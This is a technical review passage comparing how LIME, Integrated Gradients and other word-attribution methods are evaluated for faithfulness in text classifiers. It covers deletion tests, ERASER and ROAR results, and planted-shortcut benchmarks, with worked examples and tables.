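| SST-2 | Sentiment of sentences | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Quora | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.21 | 0.14 |

A τ of 0.11 means that LIME and Integrated Gradients put about 55% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement between methods also varied greatly with the type of model. On SST-2, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the BiLSTM but 0.05 for DistilBERT.

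Noise probably lowered some of these correlations. Neely and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 copies, but Burger and colleagues found that explanations of reviews only began to settle at 4,000. Kendall's τ also gives the same weight to the order of two unimportant words as to the order of the top two. Running LIME twice on each text would have shown how much agreement was possible.

Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort news sentences into four topics and compared six methods on the 11 highest-ranked words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words had the same position in both rankings. This is a strict measure. If one method's top four words are A, B, C, D and another's are X, A, B, C, they share three words but none has the same position. Counting shared words regardless of position, plain gradients and gradient × input had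 61% of their top words in common. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4.

Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. To find out how people resolve these disagreements, the researchers showed another 25 participants pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts whether a defendant is at high risk of reoffending. The network used seven features, such as age and number of previous offences, and no text. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, but chose gradient × input in only 7% of those that involved gradient × input.

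About a third of the reasons participants gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, and would have hidden the shortcut in the newsgroup example.

The study's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements. It comes from the 14 participants who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules (such as using a favourite method), five had no answer, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

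Neely and colleagues argue against judging a new method by its agreement with established ones, as several earlier papers had done. A ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. The conflicting scores for "good" in "not good" measure different things, and anyone choosing between them needs to decide what they want to measure.

### When instability shows a fault

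Two LIME runs with the same settings on the same text and classifier estimate the same scores, so any difference between their results is direct evidence of error. If they give a word scores of 0.30 and 0.10, at least one is off by 0.10 or more from the score LIME would reach with unlimited copies. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't remove the error, which the user can no longer detect by comparing runs.

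The inference is much weaker when the model changes. Zafar and colleagues treat two classifiers with nearly the same predictions as almost functionally equivalent and expect them to have the same scores. But labels reveal little about how a classifier responds to its input. Suppose a second film-review classifier differs from the original only in its output for "not":

| Text | Original classifier | Second classifier |
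|---|---|---|
| (empty text) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| not good | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two classifiers agree on the labels for "good", "not" and "not good", and they give "not good" the same probability. But deleting "good" from "not good" raises the first classifier's output by 0.3 and does not change the second's. If both follow the simplest formula that fits their outputs, Integrated Gradients gives "good" +0.05 and "not" −0.45 in the first classifier, and +0.20 and −0.60 in the second. A method that gave the same scores for both would not show that they respond differently to the deletion.

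The two classifiers' outputs for "not" differ, so implementation invariance does not require equal scores here either. Integrated Gradients can therefore satisfy the axiom and still do badly in the retraining test. A fairer test would first compare the two classifiers' probabilities on many altered texts, and require similar scores only where those probabilities were similar.

Even if the explanations of both classifiers are faithful, each describes only its own classifier, and the next training run may produce one that relies on other words. A company that retrains its model every month could not assume that last month's explanations still apply.

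High stability does not prove that a method is faithful. A method that always gave the first word a score of 1 would get a perfect result for reruns and retraining, but it would fail the random-weight test because its scores would not change there either. Krishna and colleagues note that people can also deliberately build models whose LIME or SHAP explanations are misleading.

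## Tests that delete the highlighted words

If a classifier relied on the words that an explanation ranks highest, deleting them should change its output more than deleting other words. Deletion tests check whether this happens. They don't require human judges or known correct scores for the words. Most automatic tests of faithfulness work this way.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that many later studies use. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text x, let r be the top-ranked words, and let x∖r be the text without them. Then

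comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should be nearly enough for the same prediction. Either measure can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the words that supposedly explained its decision.

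The imaginary film-review classifier gives "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive, so it predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.9. If the test deletes or keeps one word, the results are:

| Top-ranked word | "Negative" without it | Comprehensiveness | "Negative" with only that word | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| good | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

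Ranking "not" first is better on both measures. For a two-word text, the same ranking is always best on both, because deleting one word is the same as keeping the other, but the best ranking can differ for longer texts. For example, the earlier classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". If a review has all three words, keeping only "food" leaves the output at 1, while keeping only "about" reduces it to 0, so ranking "food" first is better on sufficiency. But deleting any single word leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is zero whichever word is ranked first.

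Deletion tests use only the order of the word scores. Under different settings, LIME and Integrated Gradients produced several pairs of scores for "not good", and "good" sometimes counted for the predicted class and sometimes against it. Every pair ranked "not" first, so they all get the same test results, 0.8 and 0.3. The tests therefore can't show which pair describes the role of "good" correctly.

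The result depends on how many words the test deletes. DeYoung and colleagues propose averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, so that the score doesn't depend on a single cut-off. Deleting more words can make the fall in probability smaller. In the example, deleting both words lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.4, to 0.5, while deleting "not" alone lowers it by 0.8. Averaged over deletions of one and two words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 if the explanation ranks "not" first and 0.35 if it ranks "good" first. In very short texts, the smallest percentages amount to less than one token, so rounding affects the average.

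### LIME in the ERASER benchmark

ERASER combines seven datasets in which people have marked the words that support each label. DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and scored its input words in four ways, using LIME, plain gradients, attention weights and random numbers. Attention weights set how much each position in a network draws on the others. The classifier was an LSTM for the two datasets with the longest texts and BERT with an LSTM on top for the other five.

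| Dataset (average tokens) | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Gradient | Random | Sufficiency: LIME | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, sentence pairs (16) | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.487 |
| CoS-E, common-sense questions (28) | 0.223 | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.226 | 0.224 |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension (303) | 0.213 | 0.077 | 0.029 | −0.079 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
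| FEVER, fact checking (327) | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| Film reviews (774) | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions (3,583) | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.000 | −0.154 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Evidence Inference, medical trials (4,761) | 0.006 | 0.046 | −0.001 | −0.128 | −0.138 | −0.026 |

LIME did better than every other method, including attention weights, on both measures for six of the seven datasets. The gradient did best on Evidence Inference, but that classifier performed poorly at its own task, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.43, so the comparison is weak evidence about the scoring methods. On e-SNLI, attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores.

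LIME has an advantage in these tests because it computes its scores from the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with words deleted, and the tests also measure the classifier's outputs after deleting words. A user who wants to know how deleting words affects the output has good reason to prefer the method that does best. The result is weaker evidence about other questions, such as how replacing a word with a synonym would change the output.

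LIME matches the comprehensiveness test more closely than the sufficiency test. Its default kernel gives almost full weight to a copy of the text that is missing a tenth of its words, but a weight of only 0.09 to a copy missing four fifths. Four of the sufficiency test's five settings keep a fifth of the tokens or fewer, so the test mostly uses texts to which LIME gives little weight. LIME still had the best sufficiency on the same six datasets.

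### The opposite ranking on the same datasets

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They tested LIME and several other methods on BERT, an LSTM and a CNN (a network that scans the text with short filters), training each network five times. They did not test Integrated Gradients, and the closest method they included was gradient × input.

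The test replaces from 0% to 100% of the tokens with a mask token, in steps of 10% and in order of score, and records the classifier's F1 score at each step. It then measures the area under the curve of these F1 scores. A smaller area is better, because F1 should drop sharply early on if the scores put the important words first. The table also includes occlusion, which scores each token by how much the output changes when a zero vector replaces it.

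| Network | Dataset | LIME | Occlusion | Gradient × input, length | Gradient × input, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | e-SNLI | 48.1 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 57.0 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 59.0 | 69.0 | 50.2 | 64.5 |
| BERT | Tweets | 42.2 | 52.2 | 37.0 | 55.5 |
| CNN | e-SNLI | 56.2 | 54.3 | 31.6 | 47.1 |
| CNN | Film reviews | 59.1 | 59.9 | 49.2 | 62.1 |
| CNN | Tweets | 65.8 | 61.2 | 35.9 | 64.5 |
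| LSTM | e-SNLI | 51.9 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 49.5 |
| LSTM | Film reviews | 44.4 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 43.6 |
| LSTM | Tweets | 55.0 | 48.7 | 36.8 | 48.7 |

The last two columns use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn the numbers for one embedding into a single score. The first takes the length of the vector, which discards the signs, and the second takes the average. Gradient × input did much better with the length, beating LIME in all nine cases. With the average, it lost to LIME on all three datasets for BERT. For the plain gradient, the length and the average gave almost the same results. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are the best.

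Integrated Gradients usually adds up a token's scores over the dimensions of its embedding. Averaging the scores ranks tokens in the same order, because every embedding has the same number of dimensions. The weaker of the two columns, which uses averaging, is therefore the better guide to how ordinary Integrated Gradients might have done. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out the differences between tokens.

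For comparison, random rankings had areas of 56.1 on e-SNLI, 49.3 on film reviews and 56.5 on tweets. LIME did worse than random on film reviews with BERT, but its result had a standard deviation of 13.7 across the five trained networks, so the difference could easily be noise.

The poor results for occlusion are surprising, since it directly measures the effect of removing each word. Redundancy may be part of the reason. In the "food" example, occlusion gives all three words a score of zero, and the same may happen in a long review with many words of praise. But redundancy alone would only make the ranking close to random, and occlusion on film reviews with BERT was much worse than random.

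ERASER also contains e-SNLI and film reviews, and there LIME beat the plain gradient on both. In this study, the plain gradient beat LIME on both with every network, whether the score was the length or the average. Several differences between the tests could explain the reversal:

- ERASER measures the probability of the predicted class, while Atanasova and colleagues measure F1 against the correct labels. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.60 is large on the first measure, but on a two-class task it changes nothing on the second.
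- ERASER deletes at most half the text when it measures comprehensiveness, while the other test continues until it has masked everything.
- ERASER removes the words, while the other test replaces them with masks.
- The BERT classifiers in ERASER have an additional LSTM.

Neither study varies these one at a time, so we can't tell which of them matters. Sarpong and Commey report similar conflicts, with evaluations on the same benchmarks disagreeing about which method is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues prove that accepted measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders, which is another reason not to expect agreement.

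Atanasova and colleagues also tested properties other than faithfulness, such as whether a simple regression model could predict the classifier's confidence from the word scores. LIME, occlusion and a method that estimates Shapley values did best on this test, as the researchers expected, because all three compute their scores from changes in that confidence. When the researchers averaged over all the properties, LIME was the best method for e-SNLI with BERT and for tweets with the CNN. For film reviews with the LSTM, it scored 0.23, below the 0.34 for random scores. LIME also took about 750 times as much computation as a plain gradient to explain a film review with BERT.

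### Recent comparisons of LIME and Integrated Gradients

Enguehard found that the result for Integrated Gradients in a deletion test can depend heavily on its baseline. A ranking that doesn't state the baseline is therefore of little use.

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, compared eight methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, on film reviews using XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, as the classifier. DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness. Its lead was clearest on "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which drop words at random with probabilities based on their scores. Integrated Gradients did best on complexity, a measure of how far an explanation concentrates on a few words. Concentrated explanations are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. SHAP agreed best with human-marked words. As the researchers expected, no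 method did best on every measure. They tested only one classifier and one dataset, so it is unclear how far these results generalize.

In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) compared SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients on a CNN and an LSTM, using about 45,000 news articles. All the real articles came from Reuters. They describe the differences between methods on the same network as moderate. They found that Integrated Gradients did particularly well on the CNN and needed fairly little computation, but they advise against generalising from one architecture to another. Their classifiers are also much simpler than most current ones.

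### Deleted text is unfamiliar to the model

A review with half its words missing is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the classifier was trained on. A fall in probability might therefore be due to the loss of important words or to the strangeness of the remaining text. This is the usual objection to deletion tests, and its best-known version comes from Hooker and colleagues.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words unambiguously caused the fall. A model familiar with the altered text would be a different model, trained on different data.

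Hase and colleagues argue that people who are told a word was "important" expect this to reflect what the model learned from its training data. But the data don't settle how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs, so its response depends partly on its random starting weights, design and training settings, which nobody intends an explanation to describe. Hase and colleagues call an explanation that depends on these things "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect.

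Suppose a BERT classifier is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its prediction for a word, a method replaces that word with the mask token and measures the change in the output. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Training with a different random seed could change that output, and therefore every score, even if the classifier's outputs for all the real words stayed the same.

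The argument also applies to the tests. In the "not good" example, the sufficiency of 0.3 depends on the model's output for a review that contains only the word "not". If retraining raised that output from 0.6 to 0.8 for "negative" but left the explanation and the output for the full text unchanged, sufficiency would improve to 0.1.

To make the altered texts familiar to the classifier, the researchers propose adding a second copy of every text during training. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label as the original. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and made the classifiers much more robust to missing words.

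They also compared five ways of removing a word: deleting it, replacing it with a zero vector, replacing it with a mask token, averaging the output over plausible replacements, and blocking the network's attention layers from using it. Some methods were less disruptive than others, but the choice of method mattered much less than the additional training.

The training also changes what the classifier's outputs for partial texts mean. A copy of "not good" might contain only "good" and still have the label "negative". After many such examples, the classifier's output for "good" estimates the label of a longer review in which only "good" is visible, rather than the label of a review that says only "good". This is a reasonable definition of absence, but it differs from the one in the original example and would give different scores.

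Retraining also doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use, because it produces a different classifier.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a test called ROAR. It removes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on inputs with missing features, their unfamiliarity can no longer explain a loss of accuracy.

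This test takes a lot of computation. Comparing LIME, Integrated Gradients and random scores at five deletion sizes, with five random seeds for each combination, requires training 75 new classifiers. The researcher also has to explain every training text. For 25,000 texts, LIME's default of 5,000 copies per text requires 125 million runs of the original classifier.

A second drawback, which Hase and colleagues mention, is that ROAR can only evaluate a large set of explanations at once, so it can't show whether the explanation of a single prediction is faithful. It also tests a new model instead of the one the scores came from. If a review contains both "enjoyable" and "superb" and the original classifier relied only on "superb", a faithful explanation will rank that word first. But a classifier retrained without "superb" can learn to use "enjoyable", so its accuracy may barely fall. "Superb"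 then seems unimportant because the remaining text carries the same information, even though the original classifier relied on that word.

A related proposal, EVAL-X, trains one separate model on texts with missing words and uses it to judge all the explanations. This avoids repeated training, but Hase and colleagues object that the separate model may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the original model.

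### Searching for the words that score best

If comprehensiveness is the right measure of a good explanation, one could search directly for the words whose deletion lowers the probability most. For "not good", this takes two runs of the classifier. Checking every set is impossible for longer texts, since a 200-word review has about 1.6 × 10²⁷ sets of 20 words, but a computer can still look for a good set without finding the best one.

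Hase and colleagues tried this on six text-classification datasets with two transformers, the same type of network as BERT. Their best method, Parallel Local Search, starts from several sets of words and repeatedly makes small changes to each, keeping those that improve the measure. They compared it with LIME, Integrated Gradients and other methods, and limited how much computation each could use.

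The simplest method compared was random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best. Neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients consistently beat it. Parallel Local Search consistently outperformed random search, by up to 20.8 percentage points. It also beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 points for sufficiency and 17 points for comprehensiveness.

Random search is a much stronger baseline than the random scores in ERASER because it runs the test on each set of words it tries and can keep the best one, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients don't use the test results. The search methods can also choose a completely different set of words for each deletion size and each measure. A ranking from LIME or Integrated Gradients stays the same across sizes and measures, so its top 10% always includes its top 5%. Some of the gap therefore comes from using a single ranking.

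The result makes it hard to treat a high score as proof of a good explanation. A search will select whatever words improve the measure, even if the improvement comes from the classifier responding strangely to broken sentences. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stayed confident after most of their input was removed, even though the few remaining words looked like nonsense to people. Those words would score very well on sufficiency. For this reason, Hase and colleagues run their search on classifiers given the additional training with missing words.

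Search can still show how much room for improvement there is. If LIME's ranking gets a comprehensiveness of 0.4 on a text and a search finds a ranking that scores 0.42, LIME's is nearly as good as any on this measure, but if the search finds one that scores 0.8, LIME's could be much better.

### Why scores for different models are not comparable

A comprehensiveness of 0.4 can be excellent for one classifier and poor for another. DeYoung and colleagues note that their measures depend on the model, so they also report results for random scores. Random scores had a sufficiency of 0.005 on BoolQ and 0.487 on e-SNLI. LIME was the best method on e-SNLI, even though its sufficiency there, 0.389, was worse than that of random scores on BoolQ.

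Take the second film-review classifier from the section on stability, which differs from the first only in its output for "not". It gives that text a 0.9 probability of being negative, instead of 0.6. If the explanations of both classifiers rank "not" first, the results are:

| Classifier | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Best possible sufficiency | Worst possible sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
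| First | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Both explanations give the best possible ranking, but the second appears more faithful because its sufficiency is lower. Rescaling each result so that the worst possible ranking for that classifier and text scores 0 and the best scores 1 corrects for this, and both explanations then score 1. For long texts, a search has to estimate the worst and best results, so a weak search can make an explanation look better than it is.

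Without such a correction, it is risky to conclude from these scores that one classifier is easier to explain than another. Atanasova and colleagues found that seven of nine methods got their best faithfulness scores on e-SNLI with the CNN, and suggest that its simpler architecture is the reason. The scores might also be better because the CNN's performance falls faster when words are deleted, whichever method chooses them.

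### Controlling how much text is kept

Decoder-only models, such as Llama and Mistral, generate text from left to right and can classify a review by writing "Positive" or "Negative". Researchers have tested explanations of these models with soft deletion, which keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The result therefore depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

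The soft measures compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets that don't overlap. Let Δ be this distance when the test keeps tokens according to their scores, Δ′ the distance when it removes them according to their scores, and Δ₀ the distance when it replaces every embedding with zeros. The measures are

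soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀,

soft comprehensiveness = Δ′ / Δ₀.

Higher is better for both, unlike in ERASER, where sufficiency should be low.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a flaw in these measures. A method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the text, so the output hardly changes and the method gets a good soft sufficiency score. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B on IMDB reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own method, beat random scores. It kept 62 words and got 0.138.

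The flaw also appears with "not good". To keep the arithmetic simple, this table uses the average fall in the probability of "negative" instead of the Hellinger distance, so a smaller fall is better.

| Score for "not" | Score for "good" | Average number of words kept | Average probability of "negative" | Fall from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.797 | 0.103 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.613 | 0.287 |
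| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.525 | 0.375 |

The first explanation doesn't distinguish between the words, but it does better than the second, which correctly favours "not". If the first also has to keep an average of one word, its scores become 0.5 each, as in the last row, and it does worse than the second.

Huang and Chan make this adjustment by raising all the scores in an explanation to a power α, which they choose so that the average score equals a target π. In the example, a power of about 6.6 turns 0.9 into 0.5. The adjustment never changes how the words rank by score. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

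They applied the adjusted measures to Integrated Gradients but not to LIME. The results for the largest model they tested, Llama-3.1-70B, were:

| Dataset | Sufficiency: Integrated Gradients | Random | Comprehensiveness: Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.185 | 0.182 |
| SST-2 | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.312 | 0.308 |
| BoolQ | 0.521 | 0.427 | 0.482 | 0.496 |
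| TellMeWhy, questions about stories | 0.572 | 0.451 | 0.351 | 0.383 |
| WikiBio, biographies | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.498 | 0.514 |
| Average | 0.601 | 0.510 | 0.366 | 0.377 |

Integrated Gradients was clearly better than random scores at finding words that preserve the output, and it had the best sufficiency of all the methods on IMDB and SST-2. But it was no better than random at finding words whose removal changes the output. Ordinary deletion tests on two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, gave similar results for IMDB. Compared with a random order, adding words back in Integrated Gradients' order restored the original label sooner, but deleting words in that order changed the label slightly less often.

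Redundancy could produce this pattern. When a text contains several pieces of evidence for a prediction, as in the "food" example, keeping one may be enough to preserve the prediction, while changing it requires removing them all. Inaccurate integrals could also have contributed, since the researchers used only 16 steps for Integrated Gradients, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed.

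Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models, but the comparison also gave it an advantage. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses by looking at the same measures they report, while the competing methods mostly ran with default settings.

Another experiment held the model's attention weights at their values for the original text. Normally, deleting words also redistributes the model's attention over the remaining words, which can itself change the output. With the weights fixed, the change comes mainly from the missing content. Integrated Gradients then did better than random scores on comprehensiveness in some cases where it had done worse before, including SST-2 with one of the two smaller models. The result therefore depends on whether the attention weights can change after the deletion, even when the model,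 texts and amount of deletion are the same.

The adjusted measures still replace embeddings with zeros, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from natural text. They suggest combining their control with more natural replacements. The method also needs scores between 0 and 1, but LIME and Integrated Gradients produce both positive and negative scores. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a word that counts strongly against the predicted class gets a high score or a low one, and raising the scores to a power can't reverse that decision.

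## Tests against known answers and human-marked words

Deletion tests don't require knowing which words the classifier relied on. Researchers can instead build a classifier that has to rely on certain words, so that they know the right answer in advance. They then check whether LIME or Integrated Gradients ranks those words highest. Another common check, which is easier to carry out, compares the scores with words that people have marked, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

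### LIME's recall test

In an early test of this kind, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regression models to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They limited each model to using at most ten words from any review, and those words can be read directly from the model. For each review, LIME made 15,000 altered copies and listed ten words. Its lists contained over 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

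The test can identify a poor method. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse than LIME on the decision trees, because changing one word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged.

But the result is weak evidence of how well LIME explains neural networks. Logistic regression is linear apart from the final conversion to a probability, so LIME's linear surrogate could imitate it easily. Most words in a review had no effect, which made the few that did easier to pick out, whereas in BERT every word can affect the output a little. Neither classifier took word order into account. Recall also doesn't count the words that LIME lists wrongly. If a tree used four words of a review, a list of ten that included all four would have 100% recall, even though the other six had no effect.

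### Shortcuts planted in the training data

Bastings and colleagues applied the idea to neural classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They had debugging in mind: a developer suspects that a classifier has learned a shortcut and wants to know which scoring method would reveal it. They took SST-2, IMDB and a set of toxic and non-toxic Wikipedia comments, and enlarged each dataset by 20% with altered texts. Each altered text contained made-up tokens at random positions, and its label depended only on those tokens. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

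- Single token: each class has its own made-up token, which decides the label.
- Token in context: the same tokens decide the label, but only if another made-up token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both class tokens appear, and the one that comes first decides the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate one that earlier studies found in BERT classifiers trained on IMDB. When a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", the classifiers' predictions depend little on the rest of the text. This shortcut involves more than one token, since "3" alone gives no information about the film.

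The researchers trained an LSTM and BERT on each dataset and checked that the classifiers used the shortcuts. These classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts with a shortcut. Classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so the ordinary words could not have produced the higher accuracy.

A method's precision is the share of its top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. Precision covers the top token for the first kind of shortcut and the top two for the others. Random rankings scored 0.10 or less. In the table, LIME uses 3,000 copies and replaces missing words with a token for unknown words. Integrated Gradients explains logits, using 1,000 steps from a zero baseline for the LSTM and a mask baseline for BERT. The gradient columns use the length of each token's gradient vector.

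| Dataset and shortcut | LSTM: LIME | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | BERT: LIME | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
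| IMDB, token in context | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Comments, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Comments, token in context | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Comments, ordered pair | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The gradient was clearly the best method for BERT on all six two-token shortcuts, but the worst of the three for the LSTM on all six. Its precision on the LSTM was about 0.5, which suggests that it usually found one token and missed the other. LIME and Integrated Gradients both found the single token in the LSTM every time, but their results on the two-token shortcuts varied widely. A developer who tested a method only on single tokens, or only on an LSTM, would learn little about how well it works on other shortcuts or models. The small differences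 in the table may be due to chance, because each result comes from one trained network and one run.

Precision also doesn't show how far down the ranking a missed token is. On IMDB with BERT, LIME's precision for the token in context was 0.77, but a reader would have to go through an average of 97 words in its ranking to find both tokens, compared with only two for the gradient. Since LIME ranked both tokens in the top two in at least 54% of the reviews, the lower-ranked one must have been more than 200 places down, on average, in the rest. IMDB reviews have about 200 tokens, so it was often near the bottom.

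### How the settings change the result

The choice of baseline had a large effect on Integrated Gradients. These are its precisions for BERT on the single-token shortcut:

| Baseline and output explained | SST-2 | IMDB | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector, logit or probability | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Mask, logit | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Mask, probability | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Padding, logit | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
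| Padding, probability | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Padding was the best baseline on SST-2 and the worst on IMDB. Explaining probabilities instead of logits made the mask baseline worse on all three datasets. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients had the same precision on BERT as gradient × input, to two decimal places, in all nine tests. This is possibly because BERT begins by normalising the size of each token's embedding. If the path shrinks the complete embedding towards zero, the later layers receive almost the same numbers at every step, and the gradients differ only in size. Averaging them then gives the same ranking as a single gradient, regardless of the number of steps.

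LIME needed more than 100 copies of each text, but 3,000 were little better than 1,000. How it removed words mattered more. On SST-2 with BERT, its precision for the token in context was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.62 when it used the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted words. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask token does worse because the training data for the classification task contains no mask tokens.

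The gradient's success depended on its settings too. Averaging each token's gradient over the embedding's dimensions, instead of taking the gradient's length, reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. The test also doesn't measure whether a word counted for or against the predicted class, which favours using the length because it has no sign.

### What a planted shortcut proves

High accuracy on the planted texts shows that the classifier uses the shortcut, but it doesn't establish what scores the words in a particular text should get. In about half of these texts, the shortcut gives the same label as the review. If a favourable review contains the token for "positive", the classifier may well call it positive with or without the token. A low score for the token would then be correct for a method that measures the effect of deleting words. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated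 the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label. The results were very similar, so this problem probably doesn't explain much of the pattern in the table.

The test also assumes that both tokens of a two-token shortcut should outrank every other word, but the accuracy checks don't show how much each token contributes. The planted tokens are also unusual because each shortcut predicts the label perfectly, while "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier was an ordinary word that appeared in some posts of both classes.

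Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, randomly change labels so that a classifier cannot predict them as well from the original text as from the shortcut. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then alter the text to match the resulting label. With two classes, no classifier can expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r from the original text alone. At r = 0.5, the original words carry no information about the label, so any classifier that does much better than chance must be using the alteration.

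In one experiment, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with attention learned to classify these reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. If its attention weights had been a faithful explanation, nearly all the attention would have fallen on the articles. Averaged over 11 training runs, the articles received 10.3% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

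In their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues planted artefacts such as watermarks in photographs of birds. None of the five methods, including LIME and SHAP, reliably put nearly all of its scores on the altered region. The researchers tested LIME only on images and did not test Integrated Gradients, so the results don't show which of the two methods works better on text.

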